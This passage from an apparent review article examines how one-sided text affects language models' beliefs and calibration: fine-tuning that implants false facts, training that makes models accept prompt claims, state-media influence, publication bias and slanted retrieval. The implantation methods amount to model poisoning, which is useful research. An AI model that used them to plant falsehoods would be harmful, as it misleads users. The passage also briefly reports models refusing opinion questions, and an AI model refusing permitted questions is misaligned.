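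The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the answer relied on. Asking directly about cakes would have shown only whether the model could repeat the claim about baking temperature. They then challenged the claim. In one test, they warned the model in the prompt that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Finally, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones.

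The fine-tuned models used most of the claims in these tasks and kept to them when challenged, and the probes classified most of the claims as true. Claims stated in the prompt also influenced the models' answers, but the models often abandoned them when challenged. Direct editing did poorly throughout. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to a fine-tuned Qwen model, even when it wrote roughly 1,200 tokens of critical thinking before answering.

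Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A stricter set of probes, run on a smaller model, could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but failed on the most plausible falsehoods, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

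Consistency and direct statement of the claim mattered much more than whether the documents looked realistic. With the total held at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document barely changed answers to direct questions but greatly increased how often the claim affected answers to indirect ones. False answers typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well. The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before fine-tuning, which explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

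Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of the sources had little effect when they rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or absent. This was somewhat surprising, because earlier work had suggested that models learn to favour sources that look trustworthy. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief in the claim on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

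If this holds more generally, a model won't discount a manufacturer's reports just because they carry its name. But the experiment varied how prestigious the sources were, not whether they had a stake in the answer, so a model might still respond to a clear statement that the manufacturer wrote every document. The 40,000 documents also all came from one description. A careful reader who knew that would have counted them as roughly one source, but fine-tuning did not correct for it.

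The study used a judge model to decide whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, but it did not measure calibration. The researchers also dropped ambiguous answers, which may well be where a model would express doubt. Incidentally, they found that the original model declined to answer about 50% of open questions about events after the training data ended, while the fine-tuned models declined about 20%. This suggests that the fine-tuned models became less hesitant, but refusals are a crude measure of confidence. A calibration test would also need true claims alongside the false ones, to see how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

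### Implanting a claim through the prompt

Fine-tuning a new model for every claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to accept any claim in a marked part of its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact before each document during training. Then they tested the model on facts it had never trained on.

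A response counted as a success if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate of a small Qwen model rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Using more than about 100 documents per fact added little, so the number of different facts seems to have mattered more than the amount of text about each.

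In one test, a user asked the prompt-trained model whether it was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model gave up its claims more often than models fine-tuned on each claim separately, but less often than the original model with the claim in its prompt. Each separately fine-tuned model had trained on 10,000 documents about its claim, while the prompt-trained model had trained on none, so the comparison doesn't show that text in a prompt inherently has a weaker effect than text in training.

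Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. This improved resistance to challenge, but the reward was almost the same as their measure of success, and they point out that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. To check more than the model's answers, they translated its internal activity into words. When each model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far less in the trained model's translations than in the original's, which suggests that the trained model wasn't internally marking the fact as untrue.

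Most of this evidence again concerns answers, but one test used token probabilities. The researchers asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional and recorded the probability they gave to "real". Models fine-tuned on a single false claim lost much of the original model's ability to separate real things from invented ones, while the prompt-trained model kept most of it. Training on false text about one subject may therefore distort a model's probabilities on others. The score was the difference between the average probabilities for 24 real and 24 fictional things, which measures discrimination but not calibration.

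### Post-training adds overconfidence of its own

Most people use models after post-training, the fine-tuning that teaches them to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, before and after this stage. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the researchers used the token probabilities of all four options as confidence. These are the averages over the six models:

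| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Instruction tuning made the models slightly more accurate and much worse calibrated. The chat format, which labels each passage as coming from the user or the assistant, made a smaller difference. The loss of calibration varied widely across models. ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma model, but only from 0.057 to 0.109 for the largest Llama model.

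The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message and asked how likely it was to be correct. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, calibration was worse and average confidence was higher, by 16 points for token probabilities, 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal labels such as "high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

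In the multiple-choice test, though, the answer presented as the model's own was often one it would not have chosen, because the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn. The models were responding to where the text appeared, and perhaps to the question's wording, which was "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Open-ended tests, including one on school mathematics, gave similar results. The models' confidence was also incoherent. Probabilities for four mutually exclusive options should not exceed 100% in total, but the models' totaled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be their own and 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

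The type of fine-tuning seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model. The version fine-tuned on example conversations, still with log loss, was better calibrated than the version further trained on preferences between pairs of replies. This fits their theory, because preference training no longer penalises a model for moving away from the frequencies in the text.

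Kalai and colleagues suggest that models are also overconfident because most tests reward guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They didn't test this argument by training models under different scoring rules.

Post-training can correct some falsehoods a model picks up from its training text, and Kalai and colleagues give common misconceptions and conspiracy theories as examples. But trainers can reject only the statements they recognise as false, and the pump archive gives them no false statements to reject. Unless they train the model on real outcomes, they may leave its low estimate of the failure rate unchanged and make the model more confident in it. None of the comparisons of post-trained models here used deliberately one-sided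 text, so they don't show whether the two effects add up or partly overlap.

### Putting the failures back

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that models trained on a scientific literature full of positive results may overestimate the chance that an experiment will succeed. An obvious remedy is to add failures to the training data. As evidence that this helps, Lee cites Toniato and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model predicted the outcomes of chemical reactions more accurately when failed reactions were added to its training. Lee also cites an experiment by Sangyun Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025), in which a model trained only on failed attempts succeeded far more often at tasks where success was rare.

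Both results concern performance rather than calibration, which also depends on the proportion of failures in the training data. Adding the 150 missing reports to the pump archive would give 200 failures in 1,000, the true rate. Adding 750 failures, to match the 800 successes, would teach the model more about how pumps fail, but log loss would then push the failure rate it predicts toward 50%. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't tell from the archive how many failures to add.

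Lee proposes a more direct test but hasn't run it. Models would read the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate each trial's chance of success. Some would also see records of related trials that succeeded, that failed, or both. Lee expects worse forecasts from models that see only successes.

However, the planned measures wouldn't be enough to show whether the models are calibrated. One is AUROC, which stays the same if every forecast rises by ten points. The other is the set of forecasts for trials that failed. If 30% of similar trials succeed, a calibrated model should give all of them a 30% chance, including the 70% that fail, so a forecast well above zero for a failed trial isn't an error. Comparing the average forecast with the share of all trials that succeeded would show whether the models were too optimistic.

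## What happens when one institution or practice controls much of the record?

Researchers wrote the documents used in the fine-tuning experiments, so they knew exactly what was false. Governments, journals and companies select text on a far larger scale and rarely publish what they left out. Researchers therefore have to infer the influence of this selection from the surviving text and from models' answers.

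### Chinese state media

The most detailed evidence concerns China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies for *State media control influences large language models* because they thought no single study would be decisive. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Some of the scripted articles ran in commercial newspapers, where readers might not have known their origin.

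The first study looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from the web. Of about 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long stretches of wording with a state-coordinated article. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. A comparable search for text from Chinese Wikipedia found a twelfth as many matches. 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so the wording had spread well beyond official pages.

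Makers of commercial models don't usually disclose their training data, so the researchers in the second study looked for traces of it in the models' output. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had probably been trained on state-coordinated text, but this test doesn't measure how much that text influenced the opinions they express.

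Only the third study changed a model's training data. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary web pages. They then gave every version the same instruction tuning in English and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers.

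After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or web pages also moved the answers in that direction, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

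This is causal evidence that scripted news has an effect beyond that of other state-controlled news on the same subjects. The size of the effect in a commercial model is much less certain. Text from late in training tends to influence models more, and here the state articles came at the end of pretraining. The 80% also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

### The same questions in two languages

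If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, commercial models should describe China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese. The fourth study tested this by putting the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. The researchers translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each was originally in. The assistants then picked the more favourable answer. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

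In a wider test with a language model as judge, the figures were 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern using questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party instead of questions written by the researchers.

Because the researchers chose the language of each prompt, these two studies show that asking in Chinese changes the answer, but they can't show that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably. Censorship would also make the remaining text more favourable, and unlike scripted news, it leaves no articles for researchers to count.

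The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the national-language answers were slightly less favourable. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English, but it didn't appear for questions about other countries. This is a correlation across 37 countries, and those with little press freedom differ from the others in many other ways.

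Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. When the paper came out, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the language audit and the 37-country comparison on the newest models of the time, and reported on a companion website that the results held.

A body of text can also lean politically without any government directing it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the open training data of three model families and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. They also scored the stances of the documents and the models on eight policy issues, from −1 (everything opposes the policy) to +1 (everything supports it). The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88. This result is also correlational, and it covers only eight issues.

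To score a model, Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each statement, 30 for each of 72 wordings. A score near zero means that the model's answers switched between agreeing and disagreeing. Because the score depends on consistency as well as direction, it resembles the confidence measure based on repeated answers. But one statement was about free childcare for at least three days a week, and no outcome could prove a model right or wrong about that, so a model's stance can be extreme and perfectly consistent without being miscalibrated.

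### How much of the web comes from state outlets

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured the presence of state media across many more languages. They extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another open web collection for training models. About half are duplicates from repeated crawls of the web. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded whether the state controls each outlet's editorial decisions.

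| Language | Web pages from state media | Share of those from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

When the share is high, a few newsrooms supply a large part of what a model can learn in that language. That doesn't imply a slant, as the Norwegian and Māori figures show. The shares for Russian (1.0%) and Chinese (0.2%) are much lower because those languages have so much other text.

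The Chinese figure may differ from the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found because the two studies used different collections and counted different things. Waight and colleagues counted copied wording wherever it appeared, while Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, a method that will miss most of the copies.

State media makes up well under 1% of English pages. State-controlled outlets supplied 39% of those state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Part of the rise comes from the researchers applying each outlet's 2025 label to every year. The agency that runs Voice of America, for example, counted as independent until 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

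The rise happened in two jumps with different causes. Around 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, probably because their publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. The independent outlets' reporting still existed, but a much smaller share of it entered the record, even though no one intended to favour governments.

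Li and colleagues also compared how Russian and Ukrainian outlets cover the same dispute. They took facts from 215,984 English-language articles by Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 by Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. A model trained on this collection would see the Russian wording far more often, although the number of articles has no bearing on which description is right.

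### Retrieving one government's articles

A retrieval experiment used the same dataset, with 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Four models answered in English and in the languages of the rival claimants. In one set-up, a question in Russian retrieved articles only from Russian outlets, and a question in Ukrainian only from Ukrainian ones. In the other, every question retrieved articles from a combined pool of all the claimants' state media.

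Retrieving one country's articles moved the answers toward that country's claims. Articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers, moved them more than articles in the national language. Either the English articles are more slanted or the models accept claims in English more readily, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Searching the media of all the claimant countries together made every model's answers more consistent across languages.

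Agreement with Wikipedia, the researchers' measure of accuracy, was lowest with the pooled articles. Retrieving state media reduced agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons and increased it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia increased it in 7 of 8. But the reference answers also came from Wikipedia, which gave models that retrieved it an unfair advantage, and some of these disputes have no settled answer for Wikipedia to report. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are also old, and the scores depend only on which country each model chose, not on how confident it was.

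### Filtering as a second selection

A developer who suspects that text is slanted can remove it before training. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, did this for a model covering 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). The company first blocked websites on lists of propaganda sources, including one from Latvia's media regulator. It still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the Russian text, so it used a program to sort that text into 200 topics and deleted the topics with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

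The second step was sensible, because a list of websites can't catch copied wording. But it selected documents by subject, regardless of slant or accuracy, so it would have been as likely to remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war as a government press release. The model would then learn about the war mostly from texts in other languages, whose writers also have their own views.

Tilde pushed the filing rate for Russian documents on these subjects close to zero for every side. The resulting mixture may well be better than before. To find out, someone would have to train models with and without the filter, then test them on questions about the war that have known answers. Tilde's main benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, so they wouldn't reveal a change.

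### A literature of successes

Researchers and journals share a preference for results that confirm a hypothesis, even though no single institution decides what counts as science. Lee cites a comparison by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) of two kinds of psychology paper. In 152 standard papers, 96% of the results were positive, compared with 44% in 71 Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results.

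If selective filing explained the whole difference, the correction for the pump archive would apply here too. The odds of a positive result are 24 to 1 in the standard papers and about 0.79 to 1 in the Registered Reports, so positive results would be about 31 times as likely as negative ones to enter the literature. That figure probably overstates the effect of filing alone, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for more doubtful hypotheses, and they can also turn a negative result into a positive one by trying several analyses. Many failures never reach a journal. Lee cites a finding that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from one set of publicly funded social science experiments.

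Lee's hypothesis that models inherit this optimism is reasonable, but models are also trained on textbooks, news reports and review articles, some of which state how often research fails. Lee's paper reports that over 90% of drugs entering clinical trials never win approval. A model could repeat that figure correctly and still overestimate a particular drug's chance of approval, or it could use the figure to correct its forecasts.

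Lee hasn't run the trial-forecasting experiment or another proposed test, which would compare fields of medicine. If models were most overoptimistic in the fields where journals omit the most failures, a general tendency to say yes could not easily explain the pattern. The comparison would also have to account for differences in how predictable each field's trials are.

### Are models too optimistic about experiments?

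Other researchers have compared models' forecasts with real results, usually for different reasons. *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (2024) comes closest to Lee's forecasting test. GPT-4 identified every successful trial but only 6% of the failed ones, because it predicted success almost every time. GPT-3.5 identified fewer than 1% of the failed trials, and GPT-4o identified 15%.

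This looks like the optimism Lee describes, but yes-or-no answers can't establish it. A calibrated forecaster that gave every trial a 60% chance of success would also say yes every time if it had to choose, and would miss every failure. These models are all several generations old.

More recent evidence points the other way. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. A hypothesis might be that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. Exactly half the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave probabilities that were too low overall, and their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have earned by always answering 50%. Both models still ranked true hypotheses above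 false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 and 0.74.

The models were too ready to reject hypotheses, though Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence. The test's even split between true and false hypotheses, which the researchers created because the original data was unbalanced, may partly explain the result. If most such hypotheses are false in ordinary research, a model with realistic expectations would look pessimistic on this test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and made the ranking worse, so unsuitable starting expectations probably don't explain everything.

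All the models also overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues compared the weight of evidence a model gave each result with how much that result should have changed the odds. A small Qwen model, answering without reasoning first, changed its estimates about eight times too much. The frontier models overreacted less. A reader who overreacts to each study could quickly become overconfident in a literature that reports few failures, although this test included results on both sides.

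Models can be too optimistic when they predict the results of their own work. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents predicted a range for an algorithm's score before testing it. The actual score fell within the range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the set-up, and in four of the five set-ups, most of the scores outside the range were below it. The agents' predictions didn't improve with practice. Published successes might have contributed to the optimism, but so might a tendency to overrate their own code, and the experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations.

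Models can also exaggerate effects when they simulate the participants in psychology experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main published effects. The simulated effects were often larger than the human ones, and some were statistically significant where the original study had found no significant effect. A model that had learned from journals would be expected to produce these results, but so would one whose simulated participants were too similar to each other, since less variation makes a difference easier to detect.

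### Confidence in forecasts of research

Two studies measured models' confidence more directly and found it badly calibrated. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested predictions for registered clinical trials. Ranges that should have contained the result 90% of the time contained it only 58% to 70% of the time. The models were overconfident, but these figures don't show whether their forecasts were too favorable to the drugs or too unfavorable.

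*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came only from papers published after March 2025, so that the models would not have seen the results. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time. Their accuracy was about 20% at every level of stated confidence, so a laboratory could not use that confidence to decide which experiments to skip. Human experts also averaged about 20%, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

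Neither study shows whether publication bias caused the overconfidence. SciPredict couldn't easily do so, because its answers come from the published literature. The test therefore also leaves out experiments that researchers abandoned or never wrote up. A model that expected too many successes would score too well on such questions, for the same reason that the misled forecaster did well on held-out reports from the pump archive.

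A trial registry would be a better source of answers, but it has gaps too. Dan and colleagues used a registry to estimate how many results are missing for antidepressant trials, and made the same check for insomnia and type 2 diabetes. They found results for 66% to 79% of 131 insomnia trials and 65% to 79% of 885 diabetes trials. Anyone scoring forecasts against a registry would lack answers for at least a fifth of these trials, and those might be the ones that failed.

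### Company records

There is even less evidence about companies. Waight and colleagues suggest that companies could influence models in the same way as governments, but they didn't test this. Their only test outside state media used public health information on 41 vaccination schedules from around the world. The results suggested that other institutions can also influence models, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. That influence may be beneficial, because a health ministry is usually the right source for its own vaccination schedule.

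They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces much of the text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. The maker of the medical pump would meet the first two conditions. Its manuals, brochures and press releases might be nearly everything anyone has written about that model of pump, and its lawyers would keep the wording consistent. The third condition wouldn't hold in English, but a product name that few outsiders mention might have a similar effect.

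A customer-service chatbot that searches only a pump maker's documents has much the same problem as a model that answers a question about Crimea from Russian articles alone. Ukraine publishes its own account of Crimea, though, and the pump maker has no equivalent opponent. Hospitals and regulators hold some of the missing information, but they may depend on the maker to report it.

Whether models favour their own developers is harder to study, because a developer controls both its published documents and the model's post-training. The closest result concerns a government. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of their questions, in both English and Chinese. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training text from the effect of choices the company made to satisfy Chinese regulators, and it doesn't measure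 how the model describes DeepSeek itself.

Companies would in one way be better subjects for a calibration study than governments, because claims about their products are easier to check. A hospital can count how many of its pumps fail without relying on the manufacturer, but scoring a model's confidence that China is an autocracy requires first agreeing on a definition of autocracy. The state-media experiments varied the text but measured only which way the answers leaned, and the studies of scientific forecasts measured confidence but didn't vary the record. None of them varied how many failures a model saw and then compared its probabilities with independently recorded outcomes.

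## How far do one-sided documents move a model's answers?

Retrieving one country's state media moved models' answers toward that country's territorial claims, but that experiment didn't vary how much of the collection was one-sided. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They built a RAG system to answer 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether it is wise to sell birth control over the counter. The collection already held genuine arguments on both sides, and the researchers added documents that all argued for the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that sources supported every verifiable claim in them, so a fact-checker would have no grounds for removing them.

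For each question, the system passed the five highest-ranked documents to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote a short answer. Another model labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels, which comes to

stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) ÷ (supporting + neutral + opposing answers)

If 55 of 100 answers support the proposal, 27 are neutral and 18 oppose it, the score is +0.37. Yang and colleagues left out refusals, because counting them as neutral would make a model look more balanced whenever it refused to answer.

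| Added documents as a share of the for-and-against documents on a topic | Score when they support | Score when they oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With no added documents, the score was +0.043. It moved further in the expected direction with each increase in the number of added documents, up to a maximum of only seven per topic. Those seven made up 18.9% of the debate documents on an average topic but a larger share of the five retrieved documents the model read, about 1.7 when they supported the proposal and 1.4 when they opposed it.

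The researchers tested four more models only at the highest level. Scores ranged from +0.32 to +0.50 with supporting documents. With opposing documents, scores were between −0.31 and −0.42 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, but only −0.10 for Gemma-4-31B.

The prompt told every model to use only the documents and not to call them insufficient, so an assistant free to point out a gap might have changed its answers less. A language model also wrote the added documents, whereas an earlier test, Triedman and Shmatikov's *MillStone* (2025), gave nine models arguments written by people, taken from Encyclopedia Britannica's debate website. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time after reading only arguments against.

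Adding one argument for the other side sometimes reversed the effect. Llama 3.1 405B's answers about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 United States health insurance law, were always unfavourable when it was given only criticism of the law. Adding one favourable argument reduced the share of unfavourable answers to 6.7%.

Other positions were much harder to move. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model picked the same side at least 95% of the time when given no arguments, and every model that answered the full set had issues on which one-sided arguments did not change its answers. A few shifts went against the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, became 12 points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading arguments against one. Documents can also determine whether a model takes a side. Claude Opus 4 refused 83% of the time when asked for its position on gun control, but its refusals on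 such topics disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

### Choosing documents from both sides

If one opposing document can matter that much, a system could make sure the prompt always includes some opposing documents. Yang and colleagues put a small program between the search and the model. It labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as supporting, opposing or neutral, then picks two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. If it can't fill a category, it searches down to rank 50. They also add a warning to the prompt that the documents may be unbalanced, with an instruction to weigh the best evidence on each side.

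Together, these steps moved the stance score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350 across the four levels and two directions. The improvement was statistically clear at the three higher levels but not at 6.4%. The table compares this method with some alternatives at 18.9%.

| What the model received | Score, supporting documents added | Score, opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
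| Top five documents and the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five random documents from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Five documents chosen for varied content | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two supporting, two opposing, one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| The same selection and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction had little effect on its own because it left the documents unchanged. If all five documents oppose a policy, a model restricted to them has no supporting evidence to weigh. A model could draw on its training if the prompt allowed it, but the training text may lean the same way.

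Choosing documents for varied content helped more, even though it isn't designed to balance viewpoints. The standard method, maximal marginal relevance, picks documents that are relevant to the question but unlike those it has already picked. Five articles against a policy could be varied because they discuss its cost, safety, legality, history and effect on privacy, yet all be on the same side. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that the method can even work against balance. Two documents that disagree often use the same vocabulary, so a program that compares wording may treat them as near-duplicates and drop one.

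When the added documents opposed the proposal, the varied selection included slightly fewer of them than the balanced selection (0.90 versus 0.99 per question), yet the answers leaned further against the proposal. The model's answer therefore depended on the arguments in the other documents as well as on how many of the added ones were selected. When the added documents supported the proposal, the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

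The balancing program can still go wrong. In one case, it searched for documents against electronic voting machines and chose two that condemned online voting but favoured the machines, so the model received four supporting documents and none opposing. In another, on over-the-counter birth control, it found no neutral document in the top 50 and used a third supporting one. Unfilled quotas were rare, at 10 of 420 cases, but Yang and colleagues had added documents to a collection that already covered both sides. Unfilled quotas would be common in a collection whose owner had left out one side. If the maker of the medical pump had filed no documents about failures, the program would find no opposing documents and fill their places with more about successes.

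### When equal space misleads

Equal numbers of documents for each position are also a bad target if the evidence favours one side. Journalists use the term "false balance" for presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly supports one. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of the ways news reports can mislead, false balance arises when reporters apply a rule that is fair for opinions to verifiable facts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists both false balance and the selective choice of sources as forms of bias, and a fixed quota could replace selective sourcing with false balance.

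That would happen with the pump archive, where failures make up 5.9% of the reports but the true failure rate is 20%. If the program chose two successes, two failures and a neutral document, a model that treated the reports as representative would estimate a failure rate of 50%. Its estimate would be 30 points too high instead of 14 points too low.

False balance misleads people even when they have the information to correct for it. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016), participants saw how many film critics liked or disliked a film, or how many economists agreed or disagreed with a statement. Some also read one comment from each side and were told how the comments had been chosen. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues on which experts largely agreed and issues on which they were divided.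 On the high-agreement economic issues, they were also less likely to think experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Like the people who overlooked missing numbers in Enke's experiment, they knew the selection rule but didn't correct for it.

It isn't clear that models make the same mistake. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would resort to false balance when a user expressed scepticism about established science. None did, and a Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the consensus. But the experiment varied the user's attitude, not the documents, so a model might still read two articles on each side as a sign that scientists are divided.

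Yang and colleagues limit their method to controversial questions with no widely accepted answer, which avoids the worst cases. But someone has to decide which questions qualify, and a company could make a settled question look controversial by publishing enough about it. The method did no obvious harm when the researchers used it without adding documents. The stance score barely changed, from +0.043 to +0.033, and an AI grader's rating for coverage of the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. However, a score averaged over 210 questions could hide large changes in opposite directions, including on questions where one side has much better evidence.

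An alternative is to show each position in proportion to its support. Agrawal and colleagues propose this for opinions, so if 80% of hotel guests liked the breakfast, about 80% of the retrieved reviews should be positive about it. They labelled each document with the opinions it expressed before indexing it, then measured how far the retrieved mix of opinions was from the mix in the whole collection. Labelling reduced this distance by 18% to 48% in sellers' forums and hotel reviews.

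But they estimate what people think from the collection itself. A proportional sample of the pump archive would have 5.9% failures, which is the misleading figure. An equal quota ignores the archive's proportions, but it can't recover the true rate without outside information either. *Super Research* (2026) scores a research report by whether its certainty and mix of evidence match a reference map of the subject, but whoever builds the map faces the same problem.

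Koehler discusses a remedy from journalism called weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a reporter presents both views but says where most of the evidence lies. His results suggest that it works only partly, since the two comments still influenced participants who had exact counts. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes more encouraging research, suggesting that a strong statement of the evidence can convey a consensus while leaving room for minority views. A RAG system could include such a statement in the prompt, but its designer would first have to know the weight of the evidence, including evidence missing from the collection.

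### Single-sentence arguments

A few plain sentences arguing one side can change a model's answer. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote questions on 30 historical, political and religious topics and collected 132 one-sentence arguments, three to seven per question. He put each question to five models 50 times, with and without its arguments, and recorded the majority answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes", the side the arguments favoured, to three of the 30 questions (10%) without the arguments and 13 (43%) with them.

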